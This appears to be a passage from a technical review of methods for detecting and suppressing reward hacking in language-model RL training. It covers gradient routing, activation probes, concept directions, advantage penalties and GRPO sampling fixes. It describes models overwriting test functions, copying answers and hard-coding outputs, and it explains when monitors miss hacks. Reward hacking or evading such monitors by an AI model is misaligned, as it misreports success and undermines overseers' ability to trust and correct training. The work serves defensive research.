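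The problem starts well before hacking reaches 100%. Under GRAFT's baseline, the retain adapter learns from a group only if the unflagged answers in it have different rewards. With rewards of 0 or 1, that takes at least one unflagged success and one unflagged failure. If these have probabilities $a$ and $b$, the chance that a group of $G$ independent answers contains both is

$$1 - (1-a)^G - (1-b)^G + (1-a-b)^G.$$

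The table uses groups of 16, as in the Countdown-Code runs, and supposes that half of the unflagged answers succeed.

| Share of answers flagged | Groups with any difference in reward | Groups that can train the retain adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 98% |
| 90% | 56% | 31% |
| 95% | 33% | 11% |
| 99% | 8% | 0.6% |

Near saturation, the last column is roughly $G(G-1)ab$. So if the unflagged share falls tenfold, useful groups become a hundred times rarer, while groups with any difference in reward become only ten times rarer. GRAFT protects the retain adapter from learning to hack, but it also makes the adapter stop learning from the main environment sooner than an ordinary policy would.

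Ward and colleagues saw the extreme case in a sorting task where the model could earn reward by copying the list instead of sorting it. In the original version, prompts that did not reward copying looked clearly different, so the model could keep learning to sort on them. When they made the difference subtle, the model copied the list on every kind of prompt and never learned to sort. GRAFT could not fix this because it does not change the reward. Penalties did slightly better because they make sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

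Anchor updates are the natural remedy. They use samples from the model without its forget adapter, and that model may still make honest attempts when the full model no longer does. Leaving out anchor updates made no significant difference in Countdown-Code, but in the six toy environments it brought performance on the intended task to near zero in two and below the starting model in one other. An anchor environment without loopholes is hard to find. For the toy tasks, Ward and colleagues used the original environment with a penalty on flagged answers. GRAFT is meant to avoid pressuring the model to evade the monitor, and this penalty brings back some of that pressure.

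In some of those toy runs, hacking in the deployed model fell only after the reward had levelled off. The anchor updates could explain this late drop just as well as routing that keeps working after the gradients fade. As long as the retain adapter alone still produced some detected hacks, the penalty created differences in reward, and therefore gradients, whatever the full model was doing. These runs also had a KL penalty, which continues to move both adapters when advantages are zero. Switching off the anchors and the KL penalty once the reward levels off would show whether routing has any late effect of its own.

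### Why undetected hacks can disappear too

Undetected hacks earn full reward and update both adapters, so for gradient routing to work, something has to limit how much of the hacking behavior the retain adapter learns. Ward and colleagues suggest three possible mechanisms, and gradient decay affects each differently.

When exploration is preempted, detected hacks already earn the reward, so an undetected hack has little advantage and training barely reinforces it. Consistent with this, undetectable hacks never emerged in Countdown-Code. The vanishing advantage protects the model here, but GRAFT's baseline partly undoes that protection. In a group with six flagged hacks, one undetected hack and one honest failure, ordinary GRPO gives the undetected hack an advantage of +0.38. GRAFT compares it only with the failure and gives it +1.51. Preemption must then work mainly by making undetected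 hacks rare, since the flagged hacks crowd them out.

Inoculation works through the score gradient. The loss uses both adapters, so if the forget adapter has made every kind of hack likely, an undetected hack is already probable and its score gradient is small. A small gradient makes the hack hard for a fingerprint method to detect, but it would also keep the retain adapter from learning the hack.

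Absorption depends on how each update is split between the adapters. An advantage of 0.01 shrinks both adapters' gradients by the same factor and leaves the split unchanged, so absorption could in principle continue until the advantage is exactly zero. But the evidence for absorption is mostly indirect, and most of it comes from pretraining, where the loss has no advantage term.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct measurement. They trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, routed the Spanish ones to a removable part, and measured the gradients of new stories without masking. Relative to parameter size, Spanish stories produced much larger gradients in the removable part than English ones did. In the rest of the network, the two languages produced gradients of similar size. One would expect a clearer difference there if absorption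 kept Spanish out of the rest of the network. Shilov and colleagues conclude that gradient direction probably matters as well as size. Ward and colleagues looked for the same pattern in exploratory runs on their toy tasks but found no strong separation.

The end results are more convincing than the gradient measurements. In one of Shilov and colleagues' runs, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After the removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) removed specialist subjects such as virology from a larger model trained with half of the labels missing. The model then performed on those subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. They too attribute the advantage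 to absorption but have not tested this directly.

None of these measurements tracks absorption throughout a reinforcement-learning run. An experiment could log the gradients of undetected hacks in each adapter from the first detected hack to saturation, and compare both their directions and their sizes.

### Routing without labels

A developer has no labels for a hack that nobody has thought of. Ward and colleagues mention a concurrent blog post whose author used the LeetCode environment from *Steering RL Training* and tried to do without labels by replacing the monitor with a steering vector. This vector is the average difference between the model's internal state on hacking and honest solutions to the same problems, and about 20 pairs of solutions are enough to compute it. Averaging the differences in gradients instead gives a gradient-set gate.

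The first results looked perfect because of a shortcut in the training. Hacking in the deployed model fell from 32% without routing to zero with it, but a vector made from texts about vampires and werewolves also brought it to zero, and a random direction brought it to 9%. To make hacking appear sooner, the experimenter had added four hacks from another source to each batch of about 32 answers for the first 30 steps. The model wrote all the other answers, so a gate could separate the hacks by their source, and almost any meaningful direction picked up that difference.

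The experimenter then tested the vectors on the model's own answers, taken from the first saved checkpoint with at least one hack and one honest solution. The scores below combine precision and recall, with extra weight on precision, and a perfect gate would score 1.

| Examples behind the vector | Activations between layers | Weight gradients | Activations inside the adapter | Adapter output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
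| Hand-written pairs | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Pairs written by the model | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Vampires and werewolves | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Answers with their true labels | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The best vector made without labels scored 0.45. Weight gradients came close at 0.44, but the vampire vector scored 0.37 with them, so little of the 0.44 seems specific to hacking. The scores are probably also noisy, since in the last two columns the vector fitted to the true labels did worse than one made without them.

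All of these scores come from one checkpoint early in the spread of hacking, so the experiment doesn't measure decay. It does suggest decay is not the only obstacle, because the gate was already poor while rewards still differed. Scoring the same vectors on answers from later checkpoints would show how much worse the gate gets.

The extra weight on precision reflects a guess that false alarms harm routing more than misses do. Shilov and colleagues had varied both kinds of error in their Spanish experiment. Routing removed more Spanish than filtering did at most of the error rates where the classifier missed some Spanish, but it usually reduced English performance more.

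The blog experiment then dropped the gate and relied on absorption. It started one adapter in the hacking direction and the other in the opposite direction, trained both on every answer, and deleted the one that had started towards hacking. Hacking fell from 52.9% to 19.5%. With the two directions swapped, hacking still ended at about 22%, and the model solved slightly fewer problems. The evaluations used only 32 prompts, so the difference between 19.5% and 22% could easily be noise. Much of the reduction may come from deleting half of the trained parameters, regardless of which half.

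The type of adapter may also have held the method back. The experiment used LoRA, in which both adapters add to the same weight matrix. If each adapter could be any matrix, the weights would be $W + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$, and the loss would depend only on the sum, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_2}$$

for every answer. Without a gate, the two adapters would then learn exactly the same thing and absorption could not occur. Low rank weakens this effect but probably does not remove it. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA kept behaviours apart less well than separate neurons, which is why GRAFT uses neurons. Repeating the blog experiment with separate neurons would show how much of the remaining hacking is due to the missing labels.

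## Activation-based detectors as an alternative

The steering vectors in the blog experiment came from the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. A detector can read these numbers directly, without computing a gradient, so its readings do not fade when advantages vanish. The readings can show that an answer is a hack, but they reveal little about whether the model learned anything from it.

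### What an activation reading leaves out

A network computes its activations during the forward pass, which turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. The activations at a given position depend only on the prompt, the answer up to that point and the model's parameters. The environment grades the answer afterwards, so neither the reward nor the advantage can affect them. An overseer can therefore read the activations just as well when all eight answers to a problem overwrite `run_tests()` as when only some do.

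We can see how this relates to gradients by looking at a single weight matrix $W$. At token position $t$, it receives a vector $h_t$ and outputs $Wh_t$. By the chain rule, the answer's advantage-weighted gradient for this matrix is

$$A \sum_t \delta_t\, h_t^\top,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the derivative of the answer's log-probability with respect to the output at position $t$. Both causes of decay lie outside $h_t$. The advantage $A$ is zero when the rewards are equal, and $\delta_t$ shrinks as the model becomes certain of the tokens that depend on that position. An activation detector keeps $h_t$ and drops both of the factors that fade. The same two factors determine how an update changes the model, so the detector also loses that information.

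### Concept directions and probes

The simplest activation detector uses a concept direction, which is calculated in the same way as the steering vector. For $N$ pairs of texts with and without some property, whose activations are $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$, it is

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (h_i^+ - h_i^-).$$

The score of a new answer is the dot product $h \cdot d$.

A linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled activations. The usual kind, logistic regression, estimates the probability of a hack as $1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)})$, where $h$ is the activation vector. Training sets $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible.

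A concept direction and a trained probe can give quite different results. Suppose the activations have two independent features with bell-curve noise. Hacks are 1 higher than honest answers on the first feature, which has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 2 higher on the second, which has a standard deviation of 4. The concept direction is (1, 2), so most of the noise in its score comes from the second feature. The score ranks a random hack above a random honest answer only 67% of the time. A well-trained probe divides each difference by the feature's variance, which gives weights proportional to (100, 0.125), and it ranks nearly every pair correctly. But it needs labelled hacks, and it will use anything that separates the labels, including the topic of the problem.

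### A direction for shortcuts

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested whether a direction extracted from ordinary sentences could detect hacking in code. They trained two small open models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode problems and let them overwrite `run_tests()`. In both models, hacking came in three phases. At first, the models often replaced the tests with new ones that their own code failed. They then went back to honest attempts for about 15 steps but seldom succeeded. Finally, they returned to hacking, this time with tests that only printed a message.

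Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences for each of three concepts: taking shortcuts, deception, and awareness of being evaluated. None of the sentences were about programming. In one shortcut pair, the first sentence proposes closing support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric counts closures, and the second proposes fixing the underlying problem. They computed each concept's direction from 60 pairs and validated it on the other 20, all of which it ordered correctly.

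They then repeated the extraction on models trained with reinforcement learning, both with and without the loophole. The new directions had cosine similarities of at least 0.99 with the originals. The models evidently still represented these sentences in the same way, but this alone does not show that their hacks would keep scoring highly.

The scores of the models' own answers are more direct evidence. The average shortcut score rose as hacking spread, but stayed flat in runs without the loophole. Hacks scored higher than other answers on the shortcut direction in 97.0% of pairs, compared with 51% to 57% on the directions for verbosity, formality and code style. Scores on the deception and evaluation-awareness directions followed hacking less closely. Most successful hacks came late in training, so if the pairs span the whole run, some of the 97.0% could come from a general change in activations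 during training. The flat scores in the runs without the loophole make this less likely.

Such directions do not always transfer so well. In the routing experiment, a vector built from hand-written pairs was a much worse gate than one fitted to labelled answers.

### Putting the score into the reward

Wu and Tang also used the shortcut score to change what the model learns. Their method, Advantage Modification, first standardises the scores within a group,

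$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\max(\sigma_s,\, 0.1)},$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. It then lowers the reward of answers with above-average scores, in one of two ways:

$$r_i' = r_i - \alpha \max(z_i, 0) \qquad \text{or} \qquad r_i' = r_i\big(1 - \alpha\,\text{sigmoid}(z_i)\big)\ \text{ if } z_i > 0.$$

GRPO then computes its advantages from the new rewards.

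According to the method's description, the scores come from the last token of the prompt. But answers in a group share a prompt, so those activations would be identical, every $z_i$ would be zero and the penalty would never apply. The scores presumably come from the answers instead.

We can apply that reading to the earlier zero-variance group, where five answers overwrite the tests, three solve the problem honestly, and all eight earn a reward of 1. Suppose each hack has a shortcut score of 2 and each honest answer has a score of 1. The table uses the additive penalty with $\alpha = 2$.

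| Answer | Original reward | Original advantage | $z$ | New reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 5 hacks | 1 | 0 | +0.77 | −0.55 | −0.77 |
| Each of 3 honest solutions | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | 1 | +1.29 |

The group now has a gradient that favours honest work. The order of operations matters because every advantage was already zero after normalisation, so the multiplicative penalty could not have restored the gradient at that point. Any positive $\alpha$ gives the same advantages in this group, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the new rewards.

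Where the original rewards differ, $\alpha$ matters a great deal. In these experiments, a successful hack earned 3.5 and a failed answer that compiled earned 0.5. For a hack with $z = 1$, the sigmoid is 0.73, so the multiplicative penalty lowers the reward to 0.94 at $\alpha = 1$, which is still above 0.5, and to −1.62 at $\alpha = 2$. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell from 84.0% to 24.9% between those two settings.

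The method cannot help when all eight answers are hacks whose scores differ only by noise. Hacks that score above the group's average lose reward while the others keep theirs, and GRPO scales these differences up to full-sized advantages. The floor of 0.1 in the formula makes the additive penalties smaller, but dividing by the standard deviation enlarges them again. The resulting gradient favors some hacks over others because of noise and does not encourage honest work. Subtracting a fixed amount from every flagged answer would not help either, because all eight rewards would fall equally and the advantages would return to zero. The detector can still identify the hacks in such a group, but a group-relative method cannot learn from it without contrasting answers.

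The results with $\alpha = 2$ are below, in per cent. Wu and Tang measured hacking with the loophole open and correct solutions with it closed.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: solves | Llama-3.2-3B: hacks | Llama-3.2-3B: solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the loophole, no intervention | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Direction removed while generating | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Penalty from a language model that reads the answer | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
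| Advantage Modification, additive | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Advantage Modification, multiplicative | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Without the loophole | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

The multiplicative version did best and also lowered hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B. However, its lead over the language-model judge is modest. Wu and Tang also chose $\alpha$ using the results for Phi-4-mini, which may overstate the benefit for that model. The penalty applied from the start of training, so the experiments do not test whether it could correct a policy that already hacks every time.

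### Trained probes in coding environments

The LeetCode benchmark described earlier also tested a linear probe. The experimenters trained it on code from models that had learned to hack, but took the activations from the original model. When they subtracted a penalty from the reward of every flagged answer, none of three runs ended in hacking, and no run produced more than three hacks in total. The probe was only about 80% accurate on the answers written during training. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, made by randomly flipping one true label in ten, did worse, and one of its three runs ended in hacking. When the experimenters used the probe to discard flagged answers instead of penalising them, one of three runs ended in hacking.

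With three runs per method, these differences could easily be due to chance. Training against a probe can also weaken it. In the ten-run experiments of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, most runs still ended in hacking when the penalty came from a probe trained on other kinds of data.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems. Its labels mark whether the model tried to cheat, for instance by deleting a test or hard-coding an expected output, regardless of whether this earned a reward, so a hack whose code crashes still counts. A probe trained on these labels should flag both failed and successful hacks, whereas an advantage-weighted gradient gives them opposite signs, as we saw earlier.

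One version of the detector runs while the model is still writing. It scores each token using activations from two layers, then averages the eight highest scores. The most accurate version combines several activation scores with simple features of the finished code. On average, it ranked the cheating attempt above an honest attempt at the same problem in 99.7% of pairs, and it added 8 milliseconds of computation. Because each pair came from the same problem, the detector could not score well just by identifying problems that are easy to cheat on.

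Using the activation scores as a penalty in GRPO reduced cheating from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%. Detection stayed accurate as the policy changed, and the model still produced honest, correct solutions. The prompts in the main dataset explicitly allowed shortcuts, because Qwen3-8B rarely took them otherwise (0.9% of 4,000 attempts with a neutral prompt). On separate sets of attempts without that permission, the detectors still ranked 96% to 100% of pairs correctly.

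### Hacks that a text search would find

A small arithmetic experiment illustrates that a probe may detect hacking almost perfectly and still be useless. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO to work out sums such as 25 − 12 − 18, but the grader also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The prompt included this wrong result as the answer from "a previous attempt". Within about five training steps, the model was copying it every time.

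A linear probe on the activations ranked 99.8% of pairs correctly. But comparing the model's answer with the number in the prompt identified every hack, and the size of the answer alone ranked 98% of pairs correctly, because ignoring minus signs gives larger totals. A probe trained on shuffled labels performed close to chance, so the original probe had learned a real signal, but everything it had learned was also visible in the text.

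The experimenter then tried to produce a hack that would be harder to see by requiring at least four lines of working. The model learned to do the arithmetic, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. GRPO can reinforce only what the model sometimes writes, and the model never wrote plausible steps that ended at the wrong value. The experimenter concludes that probes offer little when a program can check the answer.

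This fits `run_tests()`, where searching for the function's name is enough, but it does not extend to every automatically graded task. The BigMath hacks described earlier did come with plausible derivations, and a language model reading the text missed many of the hacks. A probe would be most valuable on BigMath, but the linear classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on hidden states did poorly there, so the published probes work best on tasks where hacks are easiest to catch without them.

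### Labels that identify the model

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the features correspond to concepts people recognise, so they can be easier to interpret than raw activations.

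Three open models were each fine-tuned with two separate adapters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. For each of the last four layers, an autoencoder with 8,000 features was trained, and then a logistic regression to predict which adapter had produced a token's activations. The monitor averages the predicted probabilities over tokens and layers, and flags an answer if the average is at least 0.5.

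In further adapters trained on data in which 5% to 90% of the examples showed hacking, the detector's average score generally rose with that percentage. Measured against GPT-4o's judgements, its individual flags had F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.95 for these mixed adapters. During written reasoning, the signal started high and declined in Llama, but grew towards the end in Qwen.

Jiang and colleagues point out that the labels record which adapter wrote an answer, not what the answer does. An honest answer from the hacking adapter still counts as a hack in training. The monitor may therefore partly detect the adapter, for example by its style. The results on mixed adapters suggest that it also detects hacking, but they do not separate the two effects.

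A probe for a converged policy runs the same risk because its honest examples, like those for stored fingerprints, must come from an earlier checkpoint or from other problems. An overseer can check whether the probe only recognises the problems by testing it at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. In the arithmetic experiment, a probe tested at that point was right in only 56.5% of pairs, so the prompt alone did not explain the success of probing the model's activations later.

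### Using a probe after convergence

Like GRIFT's cluster centres, a probe fitted earlier in training can be reused later if the model's representations do not drift too far. The cosine similarities in Wu and Tang and the steady accuracy in Jiang and colleagues suggest that drift is sometimes small, but neither result guarantees that it will stay small in a longer run or for another behaviour.

Running each answer through a saved copy of the original model removes this kind of drift, since the copy's parameters never change. However, it requires an extra forward pass and gives up the main benefit of looking inside the model. The copy's activations depend only on the text, so they cannot reveal a hidden reason the trained model had for writing it.

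Even a stable probe becomes harder to use as hacking spreads. Suppose it flags 95% of hacks and 5% of honest answers. The table shows how much one can trust its classifications at three hacking rates.

| Hacking rate | Flagged answers that are hacks | Unflagged answers that are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 16% |

When 99% of answers are hacks, the probe still detects the same share of hacks, but five out of six answers it labels honest are hacks. A developer who used it to collect honest answers for further training would mostly collect hacks.

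The same probe can still measure how common hacking is. If it flags a share $f$ of all answers, the hacking rate is

$$h = \frac{f - 0.05}{0.95 - 0.05},$$

so a flagged share of 94.1% implies a hacking rate of 99%. This works when every answer earns the same reward, and it helps with the decision that vanished gradients cannot inform, which is whether the finished model is fit for release. It depends on the two error rates staying where they were when the overseer measured them.

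### From influence to a projection

Some researchers also use activations to find the training data behind a behaviour. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) derives this method from influence functions through a series of approximations, so readers can see exactly what the method leaves out.

They start with a direction $v$ for some concept and ask how much a training example $z$ affects the activation along $v$ for a test input $x$. Up to sign, the influence function is

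$$\nabla_\theta \big(v \cdot a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z),$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation, $\mathcal{L}$ the training loss and $H$ the Hessian. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix and applying the chain rule gives

$$v^\top M\, \nabla_a \mathcal{L}(z).$$

The matrix $M$ measures how changes to the parameters carry over from the training example to the test input. Replacing $M$ with the identity as well leaves $v \cdot \nabla_a \mathcal{L}(z)$. A looser step then replaces the gradient with the difference between two activations, one for the training answer $y$ and one for the answer $y'$ that the model would have written itself:

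$$v \cdot \big[a(y) - a(y')\big].$$

Dropping the second term gives $v \cdot a(y)$, which is an ordinary concept score.

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so $a(y)$ and $a(y')$ have the same average and their difference averages zero, just as score gradients do. If every answer is a hack, the difference along a hacking direction should also be small for each individual answer. The concept score stays large only because the last step removed the comparison with what the model already does. Kowal and colleagues note the same drawback for supervised data, where the score can be high for examples that resemble the model's existing answers and would teach it little.

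Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* compares activations to study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected. After DPO, the open model OLMo 2 7B complied with certain harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire averaged the change in activations between the old refusals and the new harmful answers over 150 prompts. For each training pair, it then subtracted the rejected answer's activation from the accepted answer's, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the average change.

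Retraining without the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Keeping those pairs but swapping their accepted and rejected labels reduced it by 78%. Most of the highest-ranked pairs that Goodfire inspected rewarded compliance with a harmful request, so the method had found a plausible cause.

The accepted and rejected labels play the same role as advantages in reinforcement learning. A version for GRPO would multiply each answer's activation by its advantage and sum the results. In a zero-variance group, every advantage is zero, so the sum is zero too. Activations therefore avoid the decay when they are used to recognise a behaviour, but not when they are used to attribute learning to a rollout, because attribution requires weighting them by the advantage.

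### Conflicting comparisons with gradients

Several teams have compared activation and gradient methods by removing the data each selects and retraining, with conflicting results. Goodfire's probe beat an adapted LESS when it removed 30,000 pairs, using about a tenth of the compute, but LESS and a language-model judge did better when the fewest pairs were removed. When Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples, gradient influence targeting a concept direction worked best. Plain concept scores were about 20 times faster. They were competitive when the training data resembled the test questions but sometimes failed completely when it did not, as when training on mathematical mistakes made a model generally malicious.

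In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee found a large advantage for activations. They mixed 6,000 ordinary conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, a kind of training data that makes a model misbehave in general. Each method then removed half of the data. One of the methods, EK-FAC, uses gradients and approximates the inverse Hessian.

| Method of removal | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
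|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Linear probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The bad examples all concerned finance and the good ones mostly did not, so a method that recognised only the topic could have done well. But topic cannot explain another result in the table. EK-FAC removed more bad examples than the change-in-activations method did, yet the model retrained after its filtering was twice as misaligned, so it matters which bad examples a method removes.

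In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad career advice alone, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples changed this rate little. Removing the fifth with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples rated most harmful by WildGuard, a classifier that reads the text, made no significant difference.

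They then trained on an equal mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard ranked bad advice above good in 99.98% of pairs and EK-FAC in only 91.71%, yet filtering with EK-FAC worked at least as well. When every example shows the behaviour, as in a saturated policy, an overseer cannot work out which examples mattered most by detecting whether the behaviour is present, however accurate the detector. This limit applies to activation-based detectors as well as to WildGuard, which does not use activations.

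Differences in experimental setup explain much of the disagreement. In Rosser and Lee's mixture, the cause was a distinct group of documents, so the task was almost entirely to recognise that group. In Paulo and colleagues' first experiment, every document belonged to the group, so the documents could be separated only by their influence. The results also depend on how closely the concept direction matches the training data and how many examples are removed.

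Rosser and Lee also tried to remove seven habits that a model acquired in general instruction training, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of these habits, no method reliably beat random removal, and training only on coding problems produced many of the same habits. They suspect that the model already had these habits and that almost any training as an assistant brought them out. Refusing harmful requests was the main exception.

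All of these comparisons used supervised or preference data, where no advantage falls to zero, so the gradients still carried a signal. None of them tested either method on a converged reinforcement-learning policy.

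## Sampling and weighting fixes for group-relative methods

A developer can try to keep the gradient from vanishing instead of replacing it with another signal. Many published changes to GRPO do this. Some discard groups whose rewards are all the same, some sample more answers or reuse old ones, and some change the formula for the advantage. All of them are meant to improve training, and no published experiment seems to have run a gradient detector with and without one of them. So the effects on detectors described below are inferred from the formulas, while the effects on training were measured.

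### Discarding groups whose rewards agree

*DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling. The trainer samples $G$ answers to each prompt and keeps the group only if

$$0 < \text{number of correct answers} < G.$$

DAPO's dynamic sampling rule draws new prompts until the batch is full. Adding this rule to GRPO after four other changes raised the open model Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain from any of the five changes, though the gain might have been different if they had been added in another order.

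The number of answers the trainer must sample depends on how often a group contains both a pass and a failure. If the coding model passes 99% of the time on every problem, only 7.7% of groups of eight do. The trainer must then sample about 13 groups, or 104 answers, for each group it keeps. A batch of 512 usable groups takes about 53,000 answers instead of 4,096.

| Success rate | Groups of eight drawn per usable group | Answers per usable group | Answers if the trainer stays with one prompt |
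|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 12.9 | 104 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 125 | 1,004 | 1,000 |

The last column is for a trainer that keeps sampling answers to the same prompt until it has at least one pass and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the expected number of answers as $\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$. Near saturation, both methods need about $1/(1-p)$ answers, because every usable group needs a failure and each answer fails with probability $1-p$.

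In training runs by Le and colleagues, dynamic sampling needed 2.45 times as many answers as GRPO to take the same number of gradient steps with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 5.29 times as many with an eight-billion-parameter model. The larger model solved only about 2% of the problems in a batch at first, so the trainer had to oversample about fiftyfold. With the extra answers, dynamic sampling beat GRPO on five of six mathematics benchmarks for the smaller model but on only two of six for the larger one.

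Other comparisons are also mixed. When Han and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data with each method, it scored 62.2% on the MATH-500 benchmark with DAPO and 63.6% with GRPO. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling improved the training objective but not the accuracy. *DAPO* reports that dynamic sampling changed total training time little because the run needed fewer steps. That seems plausible at intermediate success rates, but not at 99%. If generating answers takes half the time in each step, as Le and colleagues found, generating 13 times as many makes the step seven times as long.

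Some filters use wider limits. *Logics-STEM* (2026) drops any group whose average score is below 0.1 or above 0.95. A run without this filter collapsed early, but it also lacked a filter on answer length, so either omission could have caused the collapse. With groups of eight and rewards of 0 or 1, these limits remove the same groups as dynamic sampling. With groups of 32, they would also remove a group with one failure, and a group in which a new hack was the only pass. Removing groups of the latter kind could slow the spread of a hack on hard problems.

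A trainer can save some computation by predicting which groups of answers will all receive the same reward. *LEEPS* (2026) and *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) choose prompts before generating any answers. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) decide partway through generation. Their model plays ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and makes eight attempts at each task. After ten moves, they compare the eight action sequences and abandon the group if they are nearly identical. Training finished 10.7% sooner on average.

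### What a filtered batch hides

Dynamic sampling restores the batch gradient. At a 99% success rate, all 512 groups contribute instead of about 40, so the noise relative to the signal falls by a factor of about 3.6. Zhai and Wang measured a milder version of this effect. Their rule cut the share of answers with zero advantage from about 40% to 28%, and the gradient became 1.16 times as long. Averaging over fewer zeros would lengthen it by a factor of 0.72/0.60, or 1.2.

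However, discarding other groups does not change the gradient of an individual answer. In a group with seven passes and one failure, each pass has an advantage of 0.38 either way. A detector that examines one rollout at a time therefore gets more usable rollouts per batch, but the signal from each one is no stronger.

The filter also changes which prompts reach the detector. Suppose a hack works 99.9% of the time on 90% of the problems and 90% of the time on the rest. A group of eight contains both successes and failures 0.8% of the time on the first kind of problem and 57% of the time on the second. The second kind therefore makes up 89% of the filtered batch, though it is only 10% of the dataset. Problems on which the hack never fails are absent from the filtered batch.

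An overseer who estimates the hacking rate from the filtered batch will also get it wrong. Suppose every pass is a hack. At a success rate of 99%, the surviving groups average slightly more than one failure each, so hacks make up 87% of the batch. At 99.9%, nearly every surviving group has seven passes and one failure, so the measured rate stays at about 87% as the true rate approaches 100%.

This minimum number of failures might help a method that depends on contrast between answers. GRIFT, the fingerprint detector from Wang and colleagues, broke down once hacks exceeded 90% of answers. By the earlier calculation, K-means requires two clusters to be about 2.4 standard deviations apart when an eighth of the answers are honest, and eight standard deviations apart when 1% are. But dynamic sampling selects the minority for having failed, and failed answers aren't necessarily honest. If the failures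 are hacks whose code crashed, the clusters would separate working code from broken code.

The simplest remedy is to run the detector before the filter. The discarded answers already exist, so reading their activations or score gradients requires only the detector's own computation. This is impossible if the trainer skips a prompt in advance, and harder if it abandons a group partway. In a test on 100 recorded groups, Zhai and Wang's rule would have stopped seven of the 14 groups in which every attempt succeeded, because all eight attempts in each of those seven began with nearly the same actions. A well-established hack would produce the same pattern.

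Dynamic sampling can change the training mixture without the team noticing. In the training run reported in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a judge model graded 70% of the prompts, and automatic checks with rewards of 0 or 1 graded the other 30%. Dynamic sampling discarded 35% to 49% of the automatically graded groups and none of the judged ones, so the split became roughly 80:20. The team's original monitor covered only the judged prompts and did not detect the shift. An environment with a universal hack could disappear from a mixed training run in the same way. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises logging the share of zero-variance groups from the first step, and an overseer would want that share for each environment separately.

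### More answers per prompt

Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare failure, but each one uses more answers. The table compares two ways to divide 4,096 answers into groups at a success rate of 99%.

| | 512 groups of 8 | 64 groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed groups | about 40 | about 30 |
| Answers with a nonzero advantage | 8% | 47% |
| Advantage of each pass in a group with one failure | +0.38 | +0.13 |
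| Advantage of the failure | −2.65 | −7.94 |

The batch contains about 41 failures either way. Larger groups compare each failure with more passes, so a detector can read six times as many answers, but each hack's advantage is only a third as large. This helps a detector that uses the cosine, but may not help one with a fixed threshold on the dot product.

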